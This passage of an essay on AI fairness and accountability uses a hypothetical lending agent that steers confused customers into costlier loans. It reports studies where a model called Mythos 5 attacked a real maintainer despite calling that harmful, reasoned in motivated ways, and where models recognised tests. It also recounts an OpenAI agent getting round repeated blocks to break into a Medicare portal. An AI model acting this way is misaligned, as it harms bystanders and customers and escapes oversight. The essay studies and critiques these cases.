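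In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mistaken belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and edited it to say, in up to 16 ways, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

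After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. Most of the other models also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

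Mythos 5 also produced bad arguments for continuing. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks caused it, but they didn't have the information about Mythos 5's training needed to confirm this.

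This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to correct a model by improving its moral judgement. Anthropic had said in May 2026 that it was using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on all its production models since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had presumably received similar training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good behaviour may generalise better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. If they are right, Anthropic faces a harder version of the gap it saw before between how models behave in chat and how they behave as agents.

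A model's judgement and conduct can also differ after it is trained to behave badly. Weckauff and colleagues found that, of their fine-tuned models that produced harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. The lender would therefore learn little by asking its agent whether it treats customers fairly.

#### Whether conduct can show acceptance

People also do things that they call wrong. A salesman who admits that steering customers is unfair but does it anyway may accept the norm and be weak-willed. So the gap between what Mythos 5 called wrong and what it did does not prove that it had no regard for the maintainer. The stronger evidence is that the facts about the maintainer made no difference to what the model did, because anyone who accepts a norm against harming bystanders should hesitate at least somewhat more on learning that someone is a bystander.

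When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. That is still alarming, but the prohibition did much more to prevent attacks than 16 statements of the facts that made the attack wrong. In this setting, the model seems to have treated an order as a stronger reason than the harm to another person. The prohibition might largely satisfy an engineer who only wanted the attacks to stop, but not a critic who wanted the model to care about the maintainer.

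Experiments like these can show that training has changed a model's behaviour, how far the change carries over, and which facts the behaviour responds to. They can't show whether a model that behaves well accepts the norm for a moral reason or has only learned what its testers approve of. The cheese experiment comes closest, since it shows that two models can behave alike for different learned reasons, but a model can learn to prefer affordable things without having any view about why affordability matters.

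Tests of conduct have a growing weakness, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, whereas three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the newer models were much better at recognising that the exercise was a test of their alignment, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from this. The lender would have a similar problem if its agent could tell a test customer from a real one.

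## Whether the fault lies in the model or in its setting

Suppose the lender's agent passes every test its engineers can devise and treats real customers as well as it did the test cases. A critic could still say that the engineers have not made it fair, because fairness is not something a model can have. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make this criticism of research on fair machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that applying these words to a tool inside such a system is a "category error".

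Selbst and colleagues complain that engineers apply their remedy to the wrong object, whereas Szasz complained that doctors were using the wrong kind of remedy. Their complaint is closer to Ryle's story about the visitor who looked for the University among its colleges. An engineer who calls a loan program fair would be like a guide who points at one college and says that it is the University.

Selbst and colleagues trace the error to abstraction, the practice of describing a program only by its inputs and outputs. Abstraction lets engineers reuse a program and prove things about it, but it leaves out the people who act on the output. Their paper describes five "traps" that result.

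### The five traps

The main example is a pretrial risk score. A program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court hearing, and a judge sees the score before deciding whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention.

Engineers fall into the *framing trap* when they model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. For example, a developer might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some figure if a court uses certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. But judges follow the scores only some of the time, so the disparity in detentions also depends on the judge. Suppose a program scores 100 defendants in each of two groups. It rates 30 in each group as high risk, and rates 40 in the first group and 20 in the second as medium risk. A judge who detains only high-risk defendants detains 30 from each group. A stricter judge who also detains medium-risk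 defendants detains 70 from the first group and 50 from the second. A third judge detains all the high-risk defendants in the first group but only half of those in the second, so the totals are 30 and 15.

The scores are the same in all three courtrooms, but only the first judge treats the groups equally. The guarantee is still technically true, because it applies only if the court uses the cut-offs, but it does not protect defendants in the other two courtrooms.

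The *portability trap* is reusing a tool in a setting it does not suit. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and predicting reoffending, loan default or poor job performance can look like the same task to them. Selbst and colleagues mention a "fair wrapper" that engineers can put around any classifier. They compare such tools to French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The designers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. The lender could make a similar mistake if it trained its agent to be fair to people with monthly salaries and then offered it to seasonal farm workers, who might be better off with flexible repayment dates, even at a higher interest rate.

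The *formalism trap* is the assumption that a mathematical definition captures everything fairness means. There is no mathematical way to choose between the conflicting definitions in the COMPAS dispute. Fairness can also depend on procedure. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. American regulators have an 80% guideline for comparing the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups, and researchers have turned it into a formula. In law, however, this comparison is only the first step. The next questions are whether the employer's test was related to the job, and whether the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less.

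A new tool can also change the system around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the *ripple effect trap*. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resent it as interference. Defendants may lie on a questionnaire about how many of their friends have been arrested. A score can even change a court's aims. Punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score at sentencing measures only how dangerous someone is. Judges who see that score every day may come to give the other purposes less weight.

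Finally, engineers fall into the *solutionism trap* when they overlook that the best remedy may involve no technology. If they start with a program and gradually consider more of its setting, they never ask whether anyone should build it. A court that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release those charged with non-violent crimes by default, and would then not need to score them. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest considering the traps in reverse order, so that engineers first ask whether a technical solution is appropriate. They do not think that fair machine learning is impossible.

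### A part and its whole

The traps are good reasons to distrust a certificate that a program is fair, but they don't show that repairing the program is pointless. Even if fairness belongs to lending as a whole, an agent that steers confused customers can make lending less fair, so correcting the agent isn't a category mistake. Harmony is likewise a relation between voices, but a teacher who corrects one singer's flat pitch improves the choir's harmony. Selbst and colleagues would probably agree that such repairs help, since they expect engineers who take account of the setting to produce fairer systems.

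Repairing a part does not always improve the whole, as Kästner and colleagues' captioning system showed. Suppose a risk score overstates the risk for one of two groups of defendants, and judges have learned to discount it for that group. If engineers correct the score without telling the judges, the judges will go on discounting it, and defendants in the other group will be worse off by comparison. To find out whether the correction helped, the engineers would have to check whom the judges detain as well as the scores.

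Some ethical faults hardly involve an institution. If the agent tells a customer that she doesn't qualify for the 9% loan when she does, it has misled her, however fair the rest of the lending industry is. The setting still matters, because the same sentence in a staff training exercise would mislead nobody. But the conversation can reveal that setting, and a model can respond to it, as models did to the security-course setting in the insecure-code experiments.

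The steering is partly a fault of this kind, because it takes advantage of one person in one conversation. It is also a pattern across thousands of conversations, in which confused people pay more than others. An engineer could see the fault in a single transcript but would need many to see the pattern.

AI alignment researchers also disagree about what they are trying to correct. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three uses of the word "alignment". One concerns preventing a takeover by advanced AI. In another, a system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users want. In the third, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the settings where people use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommendation system that maximises clicks as its designers intended can be aligned in the second sense but misaligned in the third. So two people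 may agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether a fault is "in the model".

### What each change could mend

The steering could have several causes, and the best place to intervene depends on which of them are at work.

| Problem | Changing the model | Changing the sales targets | Changing the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learned a sales habit from advertisements | Can remove the habit | Leaves the habit in place | Gives the lender a reason to look for it |
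| The lender rewards sales of 24% loans and retrains the agent on the results | Helps until the next retraining | Removes the cause | Can prohibit such targets |
| Rival lenders profit from steering | Protects this lender's customers only | Protects this lender's customers, but may cost it business | Can bind every lender at once |
| Some customers qualify only for the 24% loan | Can make the agent explain the loan honestly | Changes little | Can cap interest rates, though some people may then get no loan |

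Changing the model is the natural remedy when the behaviour comes from a learned habit, but a poor one when it comes from the lender's targets or its rivals. In the last case, the agent may be doing nothing wrong. A customer who pays 24% because she has a bad credit record may have a complaint about how society treats poor people, but retraining the agent will not lower her rate.

If the lender asked customers to confirm their repayment schedules, many would catch the misread dates even if no one retrained the agent. Engineers can therefore also address a technical fault by changing either the model or its setting, and they cannot tell which to change just from knowing that a norm is ethical.

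*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws a distinction that helps with the lender's targets. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, and *social alignment* if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. In the paper's example, Mark develops a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. The model could be identical in two versions of the story. In one, Mark is dismayed, so the system has failed by his own standard. In the other, he finds out and carries on, so the system is doing what he wants while harming other people.

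The lender's managers can ask their engineers to remove the steering, but they may never do so if they are pleased with the extra interest, even if the engineers know exactly how to stop it. Leaving a remedy unused is no evidence for the transfer premise, which is that the remedy would not work. But the researchers in successful retraining experiments wanted the behaviour to change, so their results are weak evidence of how often companies will use the same methods against their own interests.

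Economists call harms like these externalities, meaning effects on people who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated. Korinek and Balwit's examples include consumers whom an AI system manipulates into buying things and loan applicants who face unfair discrimination. Society can respond with informal pressure, prohibitions or taxes. It can place rules on the company that operates the system or on the system itself, for instance by requiring all lending algorithms to be unbiased.

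Korinek and Balwit point out that bias is easier to establish in an algorithm than in the decisions of individual loan officers. A regulator could run the paired-conversation test on the lender's agent a thousand times. Nobody could do that with a human loan officer, who would get tired, remember earlier customers and probably guess the test's purpose. In this way, the engineers' methods can make a change in the law more effective.

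### Whose agent the engineer is

Szasz asked who decides that a patient has departed from a norm, and whose agent the psychiatrist is. The psychiatrist may work for the patient, relatives, a school, the army, a business or a court. Szasz thinks that the employer limits what psychiatrists can do, though they need not share the employer's values. A psychiatrist who works for a patient may disagree with the patient's wish to remarry, but may not get others to obstruct it. One who works for a court cannot tell it that the defendant is sane and that the people who wrote the law are not.

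An engineer the lender hires to handle complaints about its agent is in much the same position. She will find it easier to report that the agent's cheerful tone misleads people than that the defect is the sales target. If she worked for a customer, she would look for the cheapest suitable loan, and if she worked for the state, she would want the lender to obey the law. Other people also have an interest, such as a customer's husband who has never spoken to the agent but must help repay the loan.

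Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that AI development lacks the default answer medicine has to Szasz's question. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they have fiduciary duties, or duties to act in another person's interests. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and those in private companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt grants that hospitals also face financial pressure, but thinks strict regulation prevents them from sacrificing patients' interests to it.

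This contrast seems right for a surgeon, but weaker for Szasz's court psychiatrist, whose employer is not the person under examination. The lender's position is also better than the general one Mittelstadt describes, because the Consumer Duty requires good faith. Even so, the engineer takes her instructions from the lender, and a customer cannot dismiss her.

An engineer's good intentions may not achieve much. Green (2021), in the opening article of *Technology Ethics in Action*, criticises efforts to improve technology by appealing to individual engineers' consciences. He argues that engineers usually have little power over company strategy, that executives can keep them from learning the full purpose of their work, and that those who protest often resign or lose their jobs while the company carries on. In his view, the most notable improvements have come from collective action by activists,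 workers, journalists and scholars. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, after employees objected, but Green adds that the company was aggressively pursuing new military contracts several years later.

#### Principals and agents

Economists have a general account of the relationship between people and those who act for them. A *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*, whose aims may differ from the principal's and who may know things that the principal does not. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies this account to AI, with people as the principals and the AI system as the agent. He argues that misalignment can arise along three axes:

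- **Objectives:** the system's formal target differs from what its principals really want.
- **Information:** the principals cannot see or check what the system is doing.
- **Principals:** different people want different things from it.

Predictive policing has problems on all three. A police force wants to reduce crime, but its software cannot observe future crimes, so it learns from past arrests. Arrest records reflect where officers patrolled as well as where crimes happened. The software sends more officers to districts that already have many, the officers make more arrests there, and the next version learns from those arrests. Residents bear the consequences, but they cannot inspect the software and have little power to correct it.

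Solving the problem on one axis may not solve it on another. The lender's agent could pursue the lender's sales targets perfectly and keep a complete record of how it does so. It would then be well aligned with the lender but badly aligned with the confused customers. LaCroix therefore thinks we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices, rather than whether it is aligned.

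LaCroix also says that talk of "solving" the alignment problem involves a category mistake, because alignment is a class of problems that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. He seems to use the term in a weaker sense here than in his earlier claim about moral dilemmas. A detective can solve particular crimes even though it would be odd for her to say that she had solved crime, and that oddity does not suggest that detective work is the wrong response to burglary. Likewise, an engineer can remove a particular instance of steering without claiming to have aligned AI with humanity.

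His main conclusion is more modest. He argues that alignment is a problem of governance "rather than engineering alone", and he presents his account as a complement to technical work. He expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its task was narrow and well defined, and few people had a direct stake in how it worked. This tendency is plausible, but the lender's agent also has a fairly narrow task, and it is hard to align because two parties want opposite things from the same conversation, which can happen at any scale.

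#### Whose values researchers mean

When a company describes a conflict like this as a technical problem, the conflict may become harder to notice. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values, chosen mainly by citation count. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 91% did not say which group's values the system should follow, and 82% used people's preferences in place of their values. They agree with the criticism that the field's technical focus, together with its talk of controlling dangerous AI, helps developers evade accountability.

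The figures are good evidence of an omission, though the sample is small, its papers date from 2016 to 2024, and the reviewers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. They are weaker evidence of evasion. A paper about a training method may leave out whose values to use because the method would work with anyone's, just as a paper about printing presses need not say which books to print. One paper in the sample makes roughly this claim for its approach. Another says openly that its model follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's raters and researchers.

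However, a developer who uses such a method always builds in somebody's values. If the lender trains its agent on ratings from its own sales staff and reports only that it has "aligned the agent with human preferences", readers cannot tell that no customer took part. The weak reading of Szasz's argument applies here too.

### Making the choice visible

Engineers can reply that somebody has to choose a norm, and that refusing to choose is also a choice. If the lender never considers how its agent should treat confused customers, the agent keeps recommending the loan at 24% rather than becoming neutral between the two. Likewise, a developer that declines to impose any values on a model leaves it with whatever tendencies it picked up from its training text.

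They can add that a developer can choose openly. It can publish its constitution or model spec, consult the public about the principles, and let outside auditors check whether the model follows them. For example, because OpenAI had published its principles, critics of GPT-4o's flattery could judge the model by the company's standard as well as their own. LaCroix recommends similar measures. Audits and incident reports give outsiders information that developers would otherwise keep to themselves, and public consultation can widen the range of people whose interests count.

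This is a good answer to the complaint that engineering *must* hide whose values a system serves, but it describes less well what companies have done. Green calls it "ethics-washing" when companies adopt the language of ethics to avoid regulation without changing much. He gives the example of Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on a European Commission expert group that wrote guidelines for AI and had only four ethicists among its 52 members. Metzinger was assigned to draft "red lines" that AI applications should never cross, but industry representatives had them removed. Green also reports that companies' internal ethics boards have lacked the authority to veto projects.

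LaCroix points out that even a fair procedure for choosing between values may produce an objective that engineers translate badly into a training target, and that people may be unable to tell whether the system meets it. He also doubts that real institutions can give everyone an equal say, because some participants have more expertise, information and power than others. These are reasons to combine a fair procedure with testing and audits, not to prefer a company's private decision, which has the same problems and gives outsiders no say.

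People may also be able to see a choice without being able to change it. If the lender published a document that said "We maximise revenue from each customer", its customers would know that the system acted for the lender, but the confused ones would probably still take the 24% loan. Selbst and colleagues suggest stronger measures for risk scores. Developers could build models whose results people can interpret, and courts could give defence lawyers a formal chance to challenge a score because of errors in the data or the client's particular circumstances. The lender could similarly record why the agent recommended each loan and let customers ask a member of staff to review the recommendation. Its engineers could build the record, but the lender would have to authorise staff to offer the cheaper loan.

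## What a corrected model still leaves owing

Suppose the lender's engineers retrain the agent so that it never again steers a confused customer or misreads a date. One customer had already borrowed £2,000 for a year at 24%, although she qualified for 9%. She repaid it all at the end of the year, with £480 in interest instead of £180. The retraining does nothing for her, and she doesn't know that anything went wrong, because the agent barely mentioned the cheaper loan.

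Another customer paid a £12 late fee because the agent tried to collect his first repayment a month early. Once the lender refunds the £12 and the agent reads dates correctly, he will probably consider the matter closed. If the lender sent the woman £300 marked "account adjustment", she would have her money back too, but many people would think the lender still owed her something. Its agent took advantage of her, and she might want to know how that happened, whether anyone noticed, and whether anyone is sorry.

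The difference between the two faults isn't always so clear. If the lender's managers had known about the dates for six months and kept collecting late fees, the man would have much the same complaint as the woman, even though the agent broke only a technical norm in his case. What is still owed after a repair and a refund seems to depend less on which kind of norm the agent broke than on what the people in charge knew, gained and hid. Those questions are hard to avoid in the steering case, because the lender kept the extra interest.

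### Answering and paying

Answerability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to people who are entitled to ask. Liability is a duty to compensate people for a harm or to accept a penalty for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate victims.

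The lender could meet either duty without the other. It could pay the woman £300 in compensation without telling her anything, or write her a frank letter without compensating her.

Cooper and colleagues also use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor must explain itself to a "forum" that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. The lender's forum could include the woman, a regulator or a journalist. Even an honest internal review would therefore not make the lender answerable to her if it never showed the review to anyone outside.

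The retrained agent could write a graceful apology to every customer in a few minutes, but it would be worth little unless somebody at the lender took responsibility for it. People usually want an apology from someone who could have prevented the harm and who now promises to prevent it happening again. Retraining still matters, because the lender's apology would seem insincere if it left the agent unchanged.

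Punishment depends more on fault. Nobody at the lender deserves a fine merely because a customer lost money, but a manager who saw the pattern and hid it might deserve one.

### "It was a bug"

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for people to avoid answering for harm. She described four barriers to accountability. Many people build a system, so it is hard to find the one at fault. Developers dismiss errors as bugs. People blame the computer. Companies own software while disclaiming liability for it.

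Nissenbaum's argument about bugs concerns how people use the word. Programmers say that bugs are inevitable in any large system, which is roughly true. But if a harm was inevitable, nobody seems to be at fault, so victims have to accept it as bad luck. According to Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, she wrote that people treat bugs as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

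An engineer who records the steering as a bug and fixes it has done nothing wrong. She may also be using the word correctly, if a bug is broadly defined as a departure from what somebody required. The problem arises when the lender gives "it was a bug" as its whole answer to the woman who overpaid.

Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes the excuse more plausible. In 1996 it may have been obvious that some people blamed bugs to avoid responsibility. Developers of machine learning systems can now say, often truthfully, that statistical methods inherently make some errors. Perfect accuracy is even suspicious, because the model has probably fitted its training data too closely and will likely do badly on new examples.

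They give the example of a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developers can say they always expected some misses. If accuracy later falls well below 94%, they can call the fall a bug. With both explanations available, the developers may never have to answer for the program's failures.

However, people chose the training data, decided that 94% accuracy was good enough, and decided whether a doctor would check the results. They can explain those choices even if nobody can explain a particular miss. Sometimes the explanation will be good. If the program finds more tumours than doctors do, and patients knew its limits, nobody may be to blame for a missed tumour.

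Cooper and colleagues point out that an unavoidable error can also become a negligent one as debugging tools improve. They add that researchers could have treated unfair discrimination as inherent in learned systems but mostly set out to correct it. Similarly, the lender's engineers can test for steering with pairs of customers who differ only in how confused they seem, so saying that nobody could have found the problem would be a poor excuse.

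"Misalignment" can serve the same purpose as "bug". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed an attack by its agents on a wiki only after Reuters had revealed it. OpenAI then called the attack an instance of misalignment, similar to others it had disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Both claims may be accurate, but they do not explain what OpenAI had known about the attack, or when.

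### If nobody foresaw it

Suppose the lender wrote sensible instructions and tested the agent reasonably well, the company that trained the underlying model was careful too, and the steering came from a combination neither foresaw. Blame usually requires that someone caused the harm and was at fault. The agent caused it but does not seem to be something one can blame, and the people seem to have done nothing wrong. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

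*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (Tollon, 2022) describes how someone might experience such a gap. A bystander sees a car hit someone and is angry with the driver, then learns that the car was driving itself. If nobody thinks the car is a fitting target for anger, the bystander seems to have no one to be angry with.

Tollon uses Strawson's distinction between people who have an excuse for a particular injury and those, such as small children, who are exempt from blame altogether. Tollon thinks AI systems are exempt, at least for now, and that they do not undermine our practice of holding people responsible.

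Exempting the agent does not excuse anyone else. If a toddler empties a stranger's handbag into a pond, nobody resents the toddler much, but people may well ask what the parents were doing. The same question applies to the lender. Its managers may not have foreseen this fault, but they gave an agent sales targets and let it talk to people who were easy to mislead, so they could have foreseen that something like it might happen.

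Some of what people owe doesn't depend on blame. Tollon borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we expect him to feel terrible, and perhaps to apologise to the family and try to console them. The lender, which unlike the driver made a profit, has at least as much reason to write to its customers as the driver has to apologise to the family.

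Compensation need not wait for a finding of fault either, because strict liability makes a party pay for certain harms without proof that it behaved badly. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for harms that many people helped to produce, paid for by those best placed to prevent them. The woman would get her £300 without having to prove which of several companies had been careless.

That leaves a smaller gap over punishment and resentment. If everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to punish. But people face this after many accidents that involve no AI, and wanting a culprit is not evidence that there is one.

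Some philosophers think the system itself could one day fill the gap. List sees no barrier in principle to an AI system that is fit to be held responsible, and Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. If they are right, Tollon's exemption could end. But the lender could still be responsible, as an employer can be when a salesman cheats customers under a scheme that rewarded cheating. The AI system would also have no money to repay anyone unless the law gave it some. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Companies will have a motive to shift blame this way whether or not AI systems ever become moral agents, so a company's announcement that its AI had accepted full responsibility would deserve some suspicion.

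### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in *Press conference* (2026). OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. After being blocked repeatedly, the agent found a way round the blocks and into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read non-public files and wrote files to the server. The government had no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal information.

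The direct damage was small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI told the government which weakness the agent had used, and officials closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. If OpenAI's only obligations were a technical repair and compensation for losses, it would have owed very little by then.

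Albanese wanted more than that. He complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had then emailed a public mailbox. According to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September. Agency staff noticed the email about a day and a half later. Albanese set up a taskforce, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee, and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police.

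Most of these demands concern people's conduct. No change to the model could make up for the four weeks in which OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australian government did not.

OpenAI first said that its models "took actions we did not intend". On 29 September it apologised for the incident and for its response. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the company called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and explained that the model was an internal one without the safeguards of its public products. That explains part of what happened, but somebody decided to let a model without those safeguards use the internet, and could be asked why.

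A week later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to appear before the committee. Altman had declined to appear. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that this was a mistake and that it is better to give people partial information early. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, adds that Kwon opened with an apology and promised immediate notice of future breaches, more monitoring during training, and a review of agent testing back to November 2025.

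Kwon gave a better answer than "it was a bug". He apologised for the company's actions as well as its model's, and he took questions from people entitled to ask them. It is less clear whether OpenAI will face a penalty. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November a reporter asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and that he did not answer directly.

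His government has accepted a recommendation to consider changing the criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Such an offence would deal with much of the responsibility gap in practice, because a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended or foresaw what the agent did, only that the company took too little care.

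### The next harm and the last one

Stopping the next harm seems more urgent than making up for the last one. If the agent is steering fifty customers a day, the lender should stop it before working out what it owes each of them. But the lender can usually do both at once, because engineers can retrain the agent while other staff arrange refunds. Prevention also can't be the only thing that matters. If the lender gave up lending and switched the agent off for good, the agent would cause no more harm, but the woman would still have overpaid by £300.

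Lawsuits can likewise continue after a repair. US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, and improving a product does not by itself end a claim about harm caused by an earlier version.

Much of the work serves both purposes. OpenAI told the Australian committee that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on having its models search some 50 petabytes of data for more such incidents. The company can train against each incident it finds and tell others who were entitled to know about it. An outside audit of the lender's agent could also show engineers where it still steers people and show the regulator which customers to ask about.

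The two aims can conflict, because if a government punishes every company that confesses, fewer companies might do so. This is a serious worry, since Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, a report by the prime minister's department, recognises that the government depends on developers for information, because developers can see most of what their models do. It recommends that the government consider requiring them to report safety incidents within a set time, and calls for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". Under the government's plans, a new regulator could also penalise companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. That seems a sensible way to reduce the conflict, provided that a company loses more by staying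 silent than by reporting an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

Retraining can also make it harder to explain what happened. If the lender overwrites the old agent and deletes its conversations, it may never find out whom the agent steered or why. It would do better to keep a copy of the old weights and the records. Its engineers could then rerun the woman's conversation with her sounding more confident, and tell her whether the old agent would have offered her the 9% loan.
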